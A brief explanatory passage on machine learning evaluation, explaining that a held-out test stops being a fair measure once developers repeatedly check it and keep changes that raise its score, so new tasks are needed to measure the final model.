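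A held-out test stays useful only while nobody uses it to make decisions. If a developer checks it after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score, the developer is optimizing for that test too and will need new tasks to measure the final model.
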